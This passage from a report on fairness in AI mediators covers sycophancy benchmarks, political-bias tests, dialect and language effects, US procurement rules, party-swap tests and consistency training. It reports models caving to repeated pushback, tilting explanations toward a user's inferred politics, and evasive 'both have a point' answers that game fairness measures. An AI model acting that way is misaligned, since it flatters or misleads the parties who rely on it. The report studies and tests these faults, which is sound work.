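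The more combative party would probably do better in mediation, though this is again an inference. Anthropic's figures on pushback and Naveed and Fain's repeated challenges both suggest that models give way under pressure from a single user, but neither study had a second person in the conversation. Suppose Tom complains whenever the model mentions the mortgage, and Maya never complains. After his third complaint, the model may leave the mortgage out of its summaries. One remedy, based on Naveed and Fain's strictest instructions, is for the model to change the summary if Tom offers new evidence or a good reason, but not because he has complained again.

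None of these studies tested whether a model favours the party who pays for it. But Naveed and Fain showed that a few lines of instructions can greatly change how a model judges conflicts, so a landlord who writes the system prompt could bias the model's judgement of a deposit dispute. A developer could test separately whether a model favours a client merely because it is told that the client is paying, by changing only the name of the payer.

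**Whose history the model stores.** Many chatbots keep a profile of the user or notes from past conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a message from an invented person, with or without a one-paragraph profile of that person. Adding the profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. The effect of the right profile fell to about 4 points when a long, unrelated conversation separated the profile from the message.

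That test also involved only one user. If Tom and Maya hold their mediation in Tom's account, the model may have a year of notes about him and none about her. Those notes would give it more information about his reasons and may make him easier to understand, though it wouldn't necessarily take his side. The simplest precaution is to start the mediation with no memory of either party.

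## Whether the judgement follows politics, culture or manner of speaking

An AI mediator that hears both parties in full and has no notes about either can still favour one of them through the standard it applies. The criticisms "ignores expert consensus", "relies on faith", "is too emotional" and "will not compromise" each fit some kinds of people more often than others, even though they sound like general descriptions of bad reasoning.

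### One dispute under two criteria

Suppose Rachel and Daniel, who are separated, disagree about vaccinating their four-year-old daughter against measles. Rachel wants the vaccine now, as their paediatrician advises. Daniel belongs to a church whose members mostly refuse it, and at first he refuses it too. After an hour he offers to agree to it when their daughter turns seven. Rachel won't accept even a month's delay.

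The mediator will judge Daniel irrational if it defines irrationality as rejecting what nearly all experts believe without offering comparable evidence, and Rachel if it defines it as refusing to change position after the other side has done so. Neither rule mentions religion, politics or sex, and a model could apply either with perfect consistency.

A party-swap test would miss this. If a developer exchanges the names, so that Rachel belongs to the church and Daniel wants the vaccine now, the rule about experts marks Rachel as irrational. The developer may correctly conclude that the judgement doesn't depend on the parent's name, but the rule still marks whichever parent belongs to the church.

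A rule isn't unfair just because it applies to one group more often. If Daniel believes that the vaccine causes autism, he is mistaken, and the mediator can show him the evidence. His daughter, who isn't a party to the mediation, bears the risk of his mistake. But Daniel may accept everything the paediatrician says about the risks and still believe he has a religious duty to refuse. It would then be wrong to say he "ignores expert consensus", because his disagreement is with Rachel about what matters.

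"Will not compromise" misdescribes Rachel in a similar way. Waiting until their daughter is seven would leave her unprotected for three years, which is most of what Rachel is trying to prevent. The rule also rewards whoever opens with the more extreme demand, because that person has more room to make concessions.

Suppose the parents are arguing about schools, and Daniel wants a church school while Rachel wants the local state school. A mediator that treats "relies on faith" as a sign of irrationality would judge Daniel irrational, because he says his values come from his faith. Rachel thinks a child should choose her own religion when she is older. No study could prove her view or his, but the mediator wouldn't count hers as irrational because it doesn't sound like faith.

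Calling someone "too emotional" is a judgement about how they speak. A listener will tend to apply it to whoever has most to lose, to people from families that argue loudly, and to women, if the listener shares the prejudice about female intuition in Fricker's example. A parent who shouts may still be right, but the criticism is fair when someone is making a choice they will regret when calm.

### What the political tests measure

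Developers have mostly tested for slant on openly political subjects. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair are for the same kind of help but come from opposing political sides, for example on Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. A Claude model grades whether the two answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Some models ran with their usual system prompts and others without, so the small gaps are weak evidence of a difference between the models.

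Newer Claude models do better. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. It refused 2.1% of the requests, down from 5.1%. The improvement in even-handedness came from requests to write funny stories that argue a political position and to persuade the user of something, neither of which a mediator should be doing.

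OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The neutral question on the US border is about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one begins with the claim that the country is being invaded. A grading model scores the answers from 0 (best) to 1, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the answering model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason.

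The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than their predecessors. The worst scores for the older models were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and liberal ones had the strongest effect. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses show any political bias, a rate that is low partly because users rarely ask politically slanted questions.

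Independent researchers examined tone and got less favourable results. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) matched 50 pairs of topics, such as Obama and Reagan or gun control and Second Amendment rights, and asked models to argue for and against each. One score measures whether the paired answers match in tone and framing, and another measures whether they are substantive and helpful. A good model needs to do well on both, because a model can do well on tone by hedging everything, or on helpfulness by arguing whatever it is asked to. The researchers also ran several models on Anthropic's public set of paired requests.

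| Model | Consistent tone and framing | Consistent helpfulness | Even-handedness on Anthropic's pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 put similar effort into both sides' requests but used noticeably different rhetoric for each. The scores are averages on a three-point scale, so 38% doesn't mean 62% of the answers were biased. GPT-5.5 also graded the answers, though the models kept the same ranking when other leading models graded them. Grok 4.3 scored 53%, far below the 96% that Grok 4 scored in Anthropic's evaluation. The newer model may be less even-handed, or the difference may come from the test setup. Anthropic warns that system prompts can appreciably change the results.

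In one example from Phan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and offered a narrower critique of particular laws and movements. It answered the same request about Christianity with a long list of harms, many of which it attributed to the religion's own teachings. A mediator with this habit might question Daniel's church more harshly than it would a mosque.

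*Poli-Bias* (2026) comes closer to mediation, because its cases have two sides. It gives models disputes between countries, then changes the countries while keeping the legal situation equivalent. Two Qwen models rejected the premise of the case for one country but not the other in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, while the other models did so in at most 2.8%. A mediator would do something similar if it accepted Rachel's account of a conversation with the paediatrician but doubted the same account from Daniel.

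### When nobody mentions politics

Rachel and Daniel never say how they vote, and they don't ask for a persuasive essay. A model could pass Anthropic's test by arguing equally well for and against compulsory vaccination and still ask Daniel three sceptical questions for every one it asks Rachel.

OpenAI's test is closer to private life. Some of its questions, such as "Are young moms happy?", don't look political, and the grader penalises language that subtly dismisses a viewpoint, such as scare quotes around the user's own words. But each conversation has only one user, so the test can't compare how a model treats two people in the same chat. Phan and colleagues' method needs a matching topic from the other side of politics, which a private quarrel doesn't have. They also point out that each biased answer may be defensible by itself, so the pattern appears only across many answers, and Rachel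 and Daniel will see only one mediation.

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers single replies. Someone may reveal a political opinion indirectly in a conversation about something else, and the model may become less helpful only many messages later.

Models can pick up clues to a person's politics from ordinary chats. In a study by Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, 38 American college students used a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini then inferred each student's politics from the chat history. The students rated the models' understanding of their views as at least somewhat accurate in 45% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4 and 71% for GPT-4.1 Mini.

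The models also explained political topics with and without the chat history, and the students rated how far each explanation reflected their own views. Using the history moved the explanations towards a student's views by about 0.25 to 0.5 points more, on a four-point scale, when the model had inferred the student's politics correctly than when it hadn't. The study was small and used older models, and newer ones may well be better at guessing a person's politics.

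In less than two weeks of messages to an AI mediator about a custody dispute, Daniel mentions his church and Rachel mentions her job at a university. If the mediator explains the risks of measles to each of them in caucus, it may stress parental choice to Daniel and public health to Rachel. Both explanations could be accurate, and each parent might feel understood. But they would return to the joint session with different impressions of the same facts, and neither would know why. The mediator could avoid this by giving both parents the same written explanation.

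### Dialect, gender, language and anger

The clearest evidence that manner of speaking matters concerns dialect. Hofmann and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024), cited by Phan and colleagues, found that language models make racist decisions about speakers because of their dialect while generating text that openly rejects racism. So a developer can't find out whether an AI mediator is prejudiced by asking it, just as Izumi couldn't have learned much by asking the mediators in Michigan. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may have improved.

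Tests that name people's characteristics give better results. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) describes two people who differ in age, race, gender or some other attribute, and asks a question about them. In one example, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old run a book club, and the model has to say which one was forgetful. If the text doesn't give the answer, the model should say the answer is unknown. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 got 100% of these cases right, and 89.9% of those where the text did give the answer. Its mistakes leaned only very slightly away from stereotypes.

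Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, got only 72.4% of the clear cases right, almost entirely because it said "cannot be determined" when the text contained the answer. Anthropic found that it was slightly more likely to do this when the right answer contradicted a stereotype. For example, if the text made clear which of two men was struggling to remember something, the model was slightly less likely to say so when it was the younger man. A mediator could be unfair in the same way, accepting a point from the parent it expects to be right but calling the matter uncertain when the other parent proves one.

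Biases against a group also don't consistently follow political lines. Phan and colleagues cite a 2025 working paper by Huff and Lucas, who found that models were quicker to classify a hypothetical incident as terrorism if the perpetrator was Muslim or right-wing than if the perpetrator was Christian or left-wing. So models may criticise Islam less harshly than Christianity when asked to criticise a religion, but treat a Muslim with more suspicion than a Christian. Daniel couldn't predict how a model will treat him from knowing that it "leans left". The partner-violence tests by Prama and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that models can also treat male and female victims differently.

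The language of the conversation may matter more than the choice of model. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 74,000 passages on 14 topics in 16 languages, some for a position, some against it and some neutral. They measured where the neutral passages fell between those for and those against. Language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the model did. They also graded pairs of passages for and against a position, and rated 14.5% of the pairs as uneven, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change. The unevenness ran in the same direction for every model.

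If Daniel writes to the mediator in Polish, his first language, its idea of a balanced answer may therefore differ from the one it has when Rachel writes in English. The Polish answer does not necessarily reflect Polish values. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight open models a political questionnaire in 14 languages, with 300 variations in wording and format. Most leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all shifted the results considerably. The differences between languages looked more like drift in the scores than distinct cultural reasoning.

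There is less evidence about anger and distress. OpenAI's charged questions drew out more bias than its neutral ones, and a common fault was amplifying the user's language. This suggests that an angry party could pull the model towards their side. But the charged questions contained stronger opinions as well as stronger feelings, and only one person was talking to the model. In a joint session, anger could also count against the speaker. Garcia Ayala and colleagues fear this would happen to a distressed victim facing a calm abuser. A developer could test for this effect by rewriting Rachel's angry messages calmly, keeping every fact, and checking whether the model's judgement of her changes.

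### Equal treatment, accuracy or silence

One remedy for political slant is to treat both sides alike. Anthropic wants Claude to give opposing viewpoints "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". This works well for the argument about schools, where the mediator can give each parent's reasons the same space and scrutiny. But if Daniel claims that the vaccine causes autism, giving equal space to the evidence for and against that claim would mislead both parents.

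Phan and colleagues face this problem because they train a model to give answers midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning one. They acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus position, but say their method affects only what the two sides dispute and leaves settled matters alone.

People who put accuracy ahead of equal treatment would have the mediator correct errors even if one side makes more of them. Daniel might get four corrections and Rachel one, which is fair if the mediator is just as ready to correct her. If she says that one in ten children who catch measles in a rich country dies of it, the mediator should say that her figure is far too high, even though she is right about the vaccine.

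A conservative might object that correcting for "accuracy" can introduce political bias. Phan and colleagues cite a finding by Fulay and colleagues that training a model to be truthful made it lean left. The true statements in the training data may have happened to suit the left, or the people who compiled the data may have chosen them unevenly. Neither explanation makes a particular correction wrong. But a party who already distrusts the model won't be reassured when it insists that it is only being accurate, so the model should show evidence that the party can check.

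Others prefer silence on contested values. Anthropic has trained Claude on several statements of character that support this, including one that describes the model's role as "to inform, not to guide personal development or challenge existing beliefs". That role may suit a chatbot that strangers ask about abortion, but in a mediation it would be a reason to avoid reality testing.

Caution can also make answers less helpful. When Phan and colleagues added Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness to Claude models, the tone of the answers became more consistent, but their helpfulness fell by about as much. Anthropic encourages other companies that build on its models to use those instructions or similar ones. A company building a mediator on these models should check whether the instructions make the model fairer or only vaguer.

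These remedies conflict less if the mediator applies each to a different part of the dispute. It should be accurate about claims the parents can check, keep quiet about whether a religious duty outweighs a medical risk, and give both parents the same chance to speak and the same kind of questions. But people mix facts and values in one sentence. When Daniel says "It isn't safe enough for her", the rate of serious reactions is a fact, while "enough" is a judgement about how much risk a parent should accept. The mediator can give him that rate and the rate of serious illness from measles without telling him how much risk he should accept.

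### Can a mediator be politically neutral?

Sceptics argue that full political neutrality is impossible because deciding which questions are settled and which are matters of opinion is itself political. Daniel may also dispute who counts as an expert. Every summary also has to put something first. Phan and colleagues point out that saying of a speech "it was received well, but it included controversial claims" leaves a different impression from giving the same facts in the opposite order. Reversing the order would also change the impression left by "Daniel objects on religious grounds, but the doctor recommends the vaccine."

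There is also no single political centre to aim for, because a position midway between the American parties may be well to one side in another country. Most of these tests use American topics. Anthropic accepts that political bias has no agreed definition, and adds that the more aspects of an answer a test covers, the fewer models will pass. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity don't get a perfect score on its test.

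A developer can tell that one model is less biased than another without having a perfectly neutral answer to compare them with. OpenAI measured a 30% improvement even though its reference answers did not score zero for bias. Graders also usually agree with each other. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of responses was even-handed, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time.

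The reply is right about comparisons, but agreement between models doesn't prove they are correct, because they may share a blind spot. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers in which one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. A mediator that discussed Rachel's argument but only politely acknowledged Daniel's might pass too. A measure of balance can also be off-centre. Phan and colleagues' training method defines balance as the midpoint between two answers written by a model, so if one is more extreme, the midpoint moves towards it.

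A mediator has an easier task than a chatbot that has to satisfy a whole electorate, because it needs to be fair to Rachel and Daniel, who can tell it when they think it isn't. Anthropic wants Claude to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support. An AI mediator can try this directly by summarising Daniel's position and asking him whether he would put it that way, then doing the same for Rachel. But two good summaries don't guarantee fair questions, and a parent who struggles to put objections into words may approve a summary that leaves something out.

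### What US federal rules require

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December memo from the White House budget office (OMB), sets out two principles for the language models that the US government buys. It follows an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

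Agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models, according to the Department of Energy's (2026) purchasing guidance. Government Executive (2025) reported that agencies also had to review existing contracts and had until 11 March 2026 to update their internal policies. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that companies bidding for federal work must measure and disclose their models' political bias.

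The government has been turning these principles into contract terms. In August 2026, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies were still objecting to the "unbiased AI principles" in a draft clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued an AI clause for new contracts at the start of October, before formal rulemaking but after incorporating some of the public comments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon has since issued guidance to its own buyers supporting the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

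The principles don't apply if Rachel and Daniel use a commercial service or an ordinary chatbot, or if a state family court buys its own AI mediator. They would apply if a federal agency bought one, for example to handle disputes among its staff. But a developer that sells to the government might train a single model for all its customers, so the principles could affect private mediations indirectly.

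Even a mediator bought by a federal agency could comply with the neutrality principle and still judge people by a criterion that counts against some groups more than others. The principle forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements, but a criterion such as "will not compromise" isn't partisan, and its developer may never have noticed the imbalance. The exception for judgements that users can readily see would help the parties more than the prohibition. A supplier could rely on it by showing both parties the mediator's criteria before the session, so they could object to a criterion before it counted against either of them.

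## How fairness to both parties can be trained and tested

Even if a supplier shows Maya and Tom the mediator's criteria, they can't tell from a single session whether the model applies those criteria evenly. The developer can test this by running the same dispute many times and changing one detail at a time, but it first has to decide what would count as fair.

### Five things a developer could measure

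Consistency means the model's judgement stays the same when the parties swap places. If it thinks Maya is wrong to expect 230,000 from a court, it should think so whether she speaks first or second, and it should judge Tom the same way if he makes that claim.

Accuracy means the model identifies errors and accepts sound claims. If Maya gets a sum wrong, the model should identify the mistake. If she says she paid the mortgage for a year and the bank statements confirm it, the model shouldn't treat her claim as doubtful.

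The developer could also compare error rates across groups. A model might catch 80% of mistakes expressed in fluent English but only 60% of the same mistakes in broken English, or it might wrongly challenge women more often than men.

Settlement terms could also be used to measure fairness. For Maya and Tom, a price of 200,000 would give each an equal share of the gain from avoiding a court sale. Over many disputes, the developer could check whether one kind of party keeps getting the larger share.

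Finally, the parties can say whether they felt heard. Hale and Gratch cite work by Curhan and colleagues on what people value in a negotiation, which covers how they feel about the outcome, their own performance, their relationship with the other side and the fairness of the process.

### Where the measures conflict

Suppose the mediator tells Maya that nothing supports an award of 230,000 and finds nothing to correct in what Tom says. It has been accurate, but Maya will probably leave feeling less heard than Tom. The developer could make their ratings more equal by training the model to flatter her or find fault with him, but either would make it less accurate.

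Equal gains can conflict with self-determination. Tom's offer of 210,000 would give Maya most of the gain. A model trained to produce equal gains would have a reason to talk him down to 200,000, even though he made the offer freely.

It is also hard to say who gained more when the parties care about several things. When Hale and Gratch asked people for their priorities before and after the dispute, their answers agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.58. Which party appears to have gained more may therefore depend on when a researcher asks about priorities.

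Equal error rates have a less obvious problem. Suppose a model reviews 100 claims by people with lawyers, 10 of them wrong, and 100 by people without lawyers, 40 of them wrong. In both groups it catches 80% of the errors and wrongly challenges 10% of the sound claims.

Among people with lawyers, the mediator makes 8 correct challenges and 9 mistaken ones, so more than half are mistaken. Among people without lawyers, it makes 32 correct challenges and 6 mistaken ones, so about one in six is mistaken. The error rates are equal, but a challenge is much less reliable when the party has a lawyer. People without lawyers may also reasonably feel picked on, because they face 38 challenges while people with lawyers face 17.

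No developer can maximise all five measures at once. Consistency and accuracy seem the best targets for training, because the mediator controls them directly. Uneven terms are more useful as a warning than as a target, because the parties control the terms. If men keep getting more of the gain than women, the developer should find out why before changing anything.

### Building a party-swap test

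A party-swap test gives the model two versions of one dispute and checks whether its judgement changes. A developer could build one like this:

1. Write down the facts both parties accept, then each party's claims and evidence.
2. Choose one thing to exchange, such as who tells the story, who speaks first, which name goes with which role, or who is paying for the mediation.
3. Write both versions and have a person check that every fact survives, since Wang found that rewriting often loses details.
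4. Ask the model the same question about each version: who, if anyone, has made a mistake, and what is it?
5. Record the answer by role, such as "the person who refused the offer", so that a change of name doesn't look like a change of judgement.
6. Repeat each version several times, and add control pairs that differ only in punctuation or a synonym.

The flip rate is the share of disputes in which the party found at fault changes when only the narrator or label changes. If x is the original version of a dispute, x′ is the exchanged version and f gives the role that the model finds at fault, then

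flip rate = (number of disputes where f(x) ≠ f(x′)) ÷ (total number of disputes).

*Position* (2026) calls this kind of requirement an invariance, meaning that a certain change to the input should not change the output, and treats sycophancy as a failure to meet it.

The control pairs matter because models sometimes change their answers for no reason. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, found that decisions changed in about 5% of 300 control pairs. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models disagreed with their own earlier verdicts 4 to 13% of the time. Small wording changes flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range, but a change in point of view flipped 24.3%. Verdicts that no one was at fault flipped most often, at 30.2%, which is a problem for a mediator because many real disputes deserve that verdict.

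Basu and Chakraborty ran swap tests on 11 models, using 3,000 short cases from ten fields such as hiring and lending. Swapping names and other signs of race or gender changed 2.2% of decisions on average, no more than random variation could explain. Swapping credentials changed 5.8%, and rewording the same statistic changed 5.0%. In finance, swapping credentials changed 22.6% of decisions. An AI mediator may therefore be more likely to favour Tom because of his lawyer's letterhead than because of his name.

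But credentials are sometimes evidence. One of the finance cases replaces a leading bank's top analyst with an investor's blog, and a sensible person might trust the analyst more. Whoever writes a swap test has to decide which details shouldn't matter, and people can dispute that decision.

A planted-error case is a dispute in which one party makes a checkable mistake. For example, Tom might insist that Maya agreed to move out by 30 June when the signed letter in the file gives 30 July. The developer should write two versions of each case, with a different party making the mistake in each, so that the model can't learn to suspect one role. The developer should also include correct claims that sound wrong, or the model may learn to challenge anything unusual.

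A mediator rarely says who is at fault, so the developer also needs to test how it behaves. The developer can let the model run whole sessions, then count the hard questions it asks each party and check whether its summaries include each party's main points.

### Why a low flip rate isn't enough

A hypothetical test set has 200 disputes, 140 balanced and 60 with a planted error. The developer runs each dispute in both orders and averages the results. The table shows how four invented models might do.

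| Model | Disputes that flip (of 200) | Planted errors where it criticises the right party (of 60) | Balanced disputes where it wrongly finds fault (of 140) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers "both have a point" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always criticises both parties | 0 | 60 | 140 |
| Always criticises whoever speaks second | 200 | 30 | 140 |
| Weighs the claims, with some mistakes | 10 | 48 | 7 |

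A developer who looked only at the flip rate would choose the model that always answers "both have a point", which never flips and finds none of the 60 errors. If Maya turned down 210,000 because of a mistake in her sums, this model wouldn't point out the mistake. Its overall accuracy is still a passable 70%, because "both have a point" is the right answer in 140 of the 200 disputes.

Counting the errors a model finds isn't enough either, because the total can hide favouritism. A model could find 45 of the 60 errors, or 75%, by catching all 30 made by whoever speaks first and only 15 of the 30 made by whoever speaks second. Running each dispute in both orders would reveal the bias.

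The developer must also count false accusations to catch the model that criticises everyone. That model never flips, and it criticises the right party in every planted-error case because it criticises both. Requiring models to state the mistake would also expose it.

A set of 60 planted errors is large enough to identify extreme models but too small for finer comparisons. If a model finds 48 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 88%. If 30 errors come from men and 30 from women, and the model finds 26 of the men's and 22 of the women's, the gap could easily be due to chance. To compare error rates across groups, the developer would need hundreds of planted errors.

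### What existing tests leave out

Researchers have built several tests of AI mediators, mostly to find out whether the mediator calms people down or brings them closer to agreement. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used six teaching exercises from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, such as a drug company and a health insurer negotiating a contract. Claude Sonnet 4 played all the parties, and another model acted as mediator and decided when to speak. GPT-4.1 inferred from each message what each party now wanted and scored how far the parties agreed.

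One study compared having no mediator with a basic one and a "socially intelligent" one, which looks for problems such as anger or misunderstanding before it intervenes. When the parties were competitive, agreement rose by 6.8 points out of 100 without a mediator, 7.0 with the basic one and 10.7 with the socially intelligent one. When the parties tended to avoid difficult topics, agreement rose by 17.5 points without a mediator and 13.3 with the socially intelligent one, so the mediator's interventions may have hindered agreement.

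These scores don't show whether the mediator was fair. If it wore Maya down until she accepted Tom's terms, agreement would rise just as much as if both had compromised. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a mediator might favour some participants because of their demographics, and leave this for later work. They also found almost no correlation (0.01) between GPT-4.1's rating of how skilful an intervention was and how much agreement improved afterwards. One reason they suggest is that a good mediator sometimes has to reveal a hidden disagreement.

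*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring how the parties feel. Its simulations are based on 330 real civil disputes from a database published by China's Supreme People's Court. After each mediation, the simulated parties accept or reject the result and rate their satisfaction. But a model's rating of its satisfaction is weak evidence of how a person would feel in its place.

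Legal experts also compared the simulations with human mediation in 20 of the disputes. On the mediator's awareness of fairness, they preferred the human in five disputes and the simulation in two, and called the other 13 a tie. These numbers are too small to show a difference.

AI mediators can be tested on real arguments from online flame wars, which are long exchanges of insults. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, collected 737 Reddit threads and picked out the two users who fought most in each. Twelve models then judged each argument, identifying unfair claims and the points where it escalated, and wrote a message to calm it down.

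For each thread, three leading models proposed principles that a good mediator should follow, and people checked the combined list. An automated grader then used the list to score the models' work. Average scores ranged only from 7.8 to 8.4 out of 10, and two Claude models scored highest. The models' messages were much longer than those by human mediators in an earlier dataset. They were also harder to read and contained fewer questions.

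The scores fall in such a narrow range that the grader may barely distinguish good mediation from mediocre. Li and colleagues also didn't swap the two users or plant any errors, so their test might not reveal a model that blames one user for an insult and excuses the same insult from the other.

*FIGS* tests whether a model can stay truthful without becoming cold. Mediators face the same problem, though the test conversations involve only one user. In each of 500 scenarios, a simulated user presses the model over five messages. A grader scores sycophancy separately from whether the model acknowledges what the user has shared. For example, a team leader might be upset about a missed deadline and insist that a colleague caused it on purpose. A good reply acknowledges her frustration and says there is no evidence that the colleague did it on purpose.

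Without special instructions, eight recent models were sycophantic in 26 to 64% of the relevant scenarios. Seven of the eight failed to acknowledge the user properly in at most 5.5%. Instructions to put accuracy first made the models much less sycophantic but often colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of sycophancy fell from 64% to 7%, while its rate of failing to acknowledge the user properly rose from 5.5% to 42%.

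Instructions that asked for both accuracy and warmth did better. Gemini's sycophancy failures fell to 25%, and it almost always acknowledged the user. The researchers had tuned those instructions against their own scoring rules, so the results show what is possible, but a developer shouldn't expect them elsewhere. A version of the test for mediation would need two people pressing the model at once, and separate scores for how it treated each. It would also need long conversations, because 94% of the sycophancy failures came after the model's first reply.

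None of these tests covers all five measures. Hale and Gratch measured points and emotion with real people, but always put them in the seller's role and so couldn't swap the parties. They asked participants for their impressions afterwards but don't report whether the participants felt fairly treated.

### A training procedure

A developer could use the same kinds of disputes to train a mediator:

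1. Generate several thousand two-sided disputes, some balanced and some with planted errors, and have people check a sample.
2. Show the model each dispute in both orders and collect several replies to each.
3. Grade every reply against a written standard. In a balanced dispute, the model should state both parties' main points and find no fault. If there is a planted error, it should identify the mistake, give the evidence and say nothing worse about the person than the evidence supports.
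4. Reward accurate judgements, and subtract something when the model judges the two orders differently.
5. Test the trained model on disputes between real people that the developer has kept out of training.

The reward for one pair of replies could be

R = (a₁ + a₂)/2 − λd.

Here a₁ and a₂ are each 1 if the model's judgement in that order is right and 0 if it is wrong, d is 1 if the two judgements differ and 0 if they match, and λ sets how much consistency matters.

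What the model learns can depend on λ and the number of planted errors. In the invented test set, the model that weighs the claims is right in 133 balanced disputes and 48 planted-error cases, and it flips in 10. If λ is 1, its average reward is (133 + 48 − 10)/200, or about 0.86. The model that always answers "both have a point" gets 0.70, so training would favour weighing the claims.

If the developer raised λ to 5, weighing the claims would earn only about 0.66, and training would favour "both have a point". Training would also favour that answer if planted errors were rare. With λ at 1 and planted errors in only 5% of disputes, weighing the claims earns about 0.89 and "both have a point" earns 0.95. At these error rates, at least 12% of disputes need to contain planted errors for weighing the claims to earn more. A developer trying to train a fair mediator could therefore end up with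 an evasive one.

### What consistency training has achieved

Researchers have tried parts of this procedure on simpler tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to two versions of a prompt. Irpan, Turner and colleagues used it to stop models from agreeing with a user's wrong answer in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). One method has the model answer a plain question, then trains it to give the same answer when the user adds something like "I like answer A, but what do you think?" Another trains the model's internal activity, rather than its words, to stay the same for both prompts.

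With the answer-matching method, Gemma 3 27B resisted wrong suggestions 80% of the time, up from 68%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 86% to 89%. Their accuracy on questions without a suggestion changed by only about a point. The developer of a mediator could similarly have the model assess Maya's claim from the documents alone, then train it to give the same assessment after Tom has called her irrational.

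The model being trained should write its own training answers. Gemini's accuracy fell from 90% to 66% when Irpan and colleagues trained it on answers that an older, weaker model had written.

A mediator needs to resist wrong suggestions but still accept correct ones, since parties are often right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four methods on two small models, using both wrong and correct suggestions. All four methods made the models less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but they reduced the influence of correct ones by about as much. The models had learned to give suggestions less weight without learning to tell good ones from bad.

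In these tests the suggestion was an unsupported opinion, so ignoring it might be reasonable. But in a mediation, a party's word is often the only evidence of what happened in private. If Maya says Tom promised to keep paying his share of the mortgage, a mediator that had learned to ignore unsupported statements might miss important evidence.

The training also worked much less well when the suggestion appeared in a new part of the prompt. Gupta and colleagues always put it before the question during training. When they moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the methods prevented less than a tenth of the errors they were meant to prevent. A mediator trained only on disputes where Tom complains at the start may still give way when he complains at the end.

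One of the four methods rewards the model for choosing an answer about as often when the user suggests it as when there is no suggestion. It did best on the larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. On the smaller one, Gemma 2 2B, much of its apparent success came from the model's tendency to answer D, which it did on 54% of questions without a suggestion. A model that often answers D whatever the user suggests looks independent, just as a mediator that always answers "both have a point" looks fair.

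Consistency training can also make a model's existing fault worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models to be sycophantic about arithmetic and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs. The answer-matching method raised it by 10 points on average, and the method that matches internal activity raised it by 19. Africa and Mani explain that these models were often sycophantic even on the plain version of a question, so the training copied that sycophancy into their answers to the other version.

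Consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in Llama models that had only learned to predict text, but hardly changed it on average in versions already trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani recommend removing sycophancy before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards.

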